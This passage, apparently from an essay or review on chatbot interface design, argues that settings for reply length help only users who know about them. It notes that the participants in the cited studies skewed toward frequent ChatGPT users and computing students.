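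Settings help only people who know about them and feel entitled to change them. We can learn little about anyone else from the interface studies, because all the participants in the Slack study had used ChatGPT, those who tried OverlapBot used ChatGPT frequently, and 16 of the 20 in the OnGoal study were students in computing or related fields. Someone who thinks the assistant has carefully judged how much they need to know may never look for a way to shorten a long reply. A button marked "shorter" beside each reply would be easier to find than a menu, but none of these studies tested one.
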